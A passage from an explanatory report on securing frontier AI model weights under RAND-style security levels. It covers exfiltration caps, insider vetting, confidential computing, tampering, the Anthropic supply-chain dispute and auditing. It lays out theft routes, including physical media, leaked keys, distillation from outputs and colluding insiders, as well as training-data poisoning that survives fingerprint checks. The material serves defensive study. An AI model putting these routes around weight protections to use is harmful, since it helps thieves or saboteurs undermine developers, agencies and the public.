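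RAND's example for SL4 would limit the data leaving over all connections combined to about 5% of the weights' size per year. For 2 terabytes of weights, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second, which is slower than an old dial-up modem and much tighter than 1 megabit per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them an excellent defense that hardly affects legitimate work, while others called them both ineffective and harmful. The SL5 draft does not specify a number for the limit.

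### What the cap does not stop

The cap slows copying over a network, but someone still has to notice the copying and stop it. The cap doesn't keep anyone from carrying a drive out of the building. To prevent this, the draft relies on escorts, paired staff and controls on physical media. RAND's version of SL5 counts drives and paper toward a total of 50 gigabytes a month.

Small secrets also pass through easily. An encryption key may be only 256 bits long, so a thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights could send out the key in a fraction of a second. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, someone can also pass on some of the methods behind a model in a brief conversation or by letting another person see a screen. A rival with enough computing power could use these methods to build a comparable model without stealing any weights.

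Someone can misuse a model or train an imitation of it using only its answers, which the enclave is designed to let out. At 25 kilobits per second, an enclave could still send out more than 30 million 500-word answers a year. The outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 also did not need its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a later report, which appears to cover the same incident, in which Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labeling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models.

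### Whether a private company can vet its own staff

Thiergart and colleagues list the limits of private vetting first among their open questions. A company can check criminal records and call references, but it cannot search intelligence files for signs that a foreign service has approached the applicant. An applicant who lies on a company form also usually risks only the job, whereas lying on the government's form is a federal crime. The draft suggests that companies may need classified contracts, an information-sharing arrangement with the government, or a new law.

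Ordinary government clearances would fit AI companies badly. Thiergart said in her talk that they take too long, and that a very high share of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens. The draft does not yet explain how to screen these employees to an equal standard. Another open question in the draft is whether privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois permit the monitoring it proposes.

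Better vetting would not settle the matter, since Edward Snowden had a government clearance when he took the NSA's documents. Dual authorization makes the company less dependent on any one judgment about a person. Suppose a company has 40 custodians, and each has a 1% chance of working for a foreign service. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33.

The chance that at least two custodians are recruited, as a theft under dual authorization would require, is about 6%. With 10 custodians it falls to 0.4%. The true figures are higher, because the calculation treats recruitments as independent, while a patient intelligence service that has recruited one custodian will look for a second. Private vetting alone is probably not enough against the attacker the draft describes, but with few custodians and strict pairing it might come close enough to be worth the effort. RAND's experts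 disagreed about how far to restrict access. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, and others thought such a reduction unnecessary or impractical.

Defense integrators have an advantage here because many already employ people with government clearances under classified contracts, one of the routes the draft suggests for developers.

### How an integrator could serve many users

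Text answers are small enough that an integrator could serve many officials under the cap. An answer of 500 words takes about 24,000 bits. At 1 megabit per second, an enclave can send about 40 such answers every second, or 1.2 million in an eight-hour day, enough for 60,000 officials who each ask 20 questions. Under RAND's tighter example, the same enclave could serve about 1,500 officials. Images, long computer programs and detailed logs use up the allowance much faster. The draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, and moving data-heavy systems inside the enclave.

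The isolated network is a harder obstacle. It is meant for a developer's internal work, and a claims examiner with an ordinary agency laptop could not connect to it. In her talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep serving a model to customers at all under SL5. An agency could put terminals in secure rooms, which would work for an intelligence unit that already uses such rooms but not for a benefits office.

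Staffing requirements also rule out many integrators at lower levels. RAND asks for a security team of at least two dozen people at SL3 and about 100 at SL4, which may be more than a small integrator's workforce. At SL3, no third-party service may have access to the weights, and at SL4, third parties also may not enter the protected setup.

An integrator can stay within these limits by using the model without holding its weights, which remain at a protected site run by the developer or a large cloud host. Where an agency needs the model on its own premises, perhaps because the network is classified, RAND proposes hardware that hides the weights from the people who run it.

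### What secure hardware can and cannot do

Confidential computing is the current form of this idea. In the version that RAND and the draft describe, a developer could place its model on an integrator's machines as follows:

1. The AI chip proves its identity and the state of its software to the developer, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. This proof is called attestation.
2. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and releases the decryption key only to that chip.
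3. The chip blocks the rest of the machine from its memory and then decrypts the weights inside.
4. It runs only signed code, which accepts prompts and returns answers but has no function for exporting weights.

An engineer with full administrator rights on the machine, such as the one Opexus left logged in, could switch the model off but could copy only an encrypted file.

Existing chips do not fully deliver this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, manufacturers do not promise that their products will resist physical attacks, and an integrator has physical access to the machines. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the memory protection also depends on a secure area in the computer's main processor, so a flaw there could expose the weights. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations, each harmless alone, to copy data out. The draft points to a 2024 research design that removes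 the main processor from the chain of trust, and to running only fixed bundles of operations checked in advance.

RAND would go further at SL5, with a sealed module that permanently holds the weights but allows queries and limited further training. In 2024 RAND knew of no such product, and it listed basic design problems, including how to copy weights into more modules when demand rises and how to stop a thief from reconstructing them from training results. Chips take years to design, so a buyer that wants these features has to request them before the manufacturer finishes the design. An agency that signs a contract in 2027 will mostly have to use existing chips.

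Even a perfect module would protect only the model, not the prompts and medical files that the integrator's application handles.

### Tampering with the weights

RAND's scale deals only with theft. An intruder who changes the weights may do more harm than one who steals them, because officials will keep trusting the model's answers. The SL5 draft covers tampering as well as theft, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program that would also protect against malicious modification and sabotage. Thiergart warned of covert sabotage that makes a model slightly worse over time, which its owner might mistake for ordinary technical trouble.

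An integrator can easily check that a finished weights file has not been altered. The developer computes and signs a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Before loading its own copy, the integrator computes that copy's fingerprint and compares the two. Reading 2 terabytes at 2 gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes, so an agency could require the check at every restart. The comparison has to run on a system that the weights' administrators do not control, or one of them could change both the file and the result.

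The fingerprint cannot reveal a fault that was already in the model when the developer signed it, such as one caused by examples an attacker planted in the training data. The draft requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate area, screen it automatically and have people review what the screening flags. It states that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and lists whether this can be fixed as another of its main open questions.

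When an integrator trains a model further on an agency's records, the weights change legitimately and no longer match the developer's fingerprint. The integrator then has to sign the new version itself, keep the old one, and run both on the same test questions. This comparison would catch a crude change but would probably miss one that affects only claims containing a particular phrase.

### Who should hold the weights

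Developers usually know the most about protecting their models, which is an argument for leaving the weights with them. But the US government, in defending the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, has treated a developer's power to alter a model or cut it off as a danger in itself. The dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions.

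On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the appeal, The Next Web reported, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

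Anthropic has replied that it cannot reach a copy of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, which is plausible for a copy already running there. But the next version has to come from Anthropic, and the military will want it because models become outdated within months. Anthropic can therefore influence the model through each update, or by declining to provide one. The Pentagon can test an update before installing it, but no test can prove that a model has no hidden fault.

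The same is true of every developer that supplies updates, including those that accept the government's terms. Control over the model is therefore a weak reason for singling out Anthropic, and the case seems to depend more on whether the government trusts the company's intentions. The argument is sound as a general warning about depending on a single supplier.

Moving the weights to the agency or its integrator reduces that dependence but adds a place from which they can be stolen. If each site that holds a copy has a 2% chance of losing it to theft in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 2% with one site and about 18% with ten. A thief needs to breach only the weakest site, so a model that its developer guards with a hundred administrators would be only as secure as the copy held by an integrator with two. A theft would harm the developer and the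 public as well as the agency that wanted its own copy.

Secure hardware could narrow the disagreement, depending on who controls the keys. If the developer has to approve each restart, it has the off switch the Pentagon objects to. If the agency holds the decryption key inside the sealed chip's protection, it can restart the model without asking anyone, while its integrator still cannot copy the weights. The chip could also enforce dual authorization between the organizations by rejecting any update not signed by both the developer and the agency. The developer then could not change the model alone, but it also could not repair a dangerous fault quickly if the agency delayed signing. No public account shows that anyone has offered this arrangement in the Anthropic case.

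### Who audits the protection of weights

Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) names them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know what the standards contain. It is not yet settled whether the standards will cover the security of weights.

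The list includes no company that mainly integrates systems for government. It also omits Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds hold copies of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for defense users. An auditor could follow a developer's weights to those clouds and to any integrator with a copy, but only if the developer's contracts allow inspections there.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), reports that Illinois will be the first US state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. The law resembles California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorized copying or modification. If Illinois auditors check developers against a similar framework, they will assess each developer's weight security against standards the developer set itself. The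 audit requirement applies to large developers of the most advanced models, so it would normally not cover an integrator that builds on someone else's model.

Some outside review already happens voluntarily. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the trust that elects most of the company's board to request outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. At least one of these reports has a section on the security of Anthropic's model weights, but reviewing a report is much less demanding than testing security by trying to break in.

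In the tests RAND describes for SL3, a highly skilled outside team gets the system's design, its code and an employee's login, and tries to reach the weights. At SL4, software inside the protected setup keeps trying to send data out, and a team searches by hand for routes the software missed. The SL5 draft is weaker on testing because it lets a company's own chief security officer certify its secure buildings, and it leaves open how much assurance this certification provides.

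Auditors also lack an agreed method. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance, which suggests that existing protocols are inadequate. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations. RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for this bias.

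None of these schemes therefore guarantees an outside check on weights held on an integrator's machines. Section 1513 could create one for defense suppliers, but it has no deadline. The developer is in the best position to fill the gap, because it owns the weights and can refuse to supply them. Its license could require the integrator to admit a testing team once a year and to report every copy it makes of the weights. The agency can ask for the test results before its official signs the authorization to operate.
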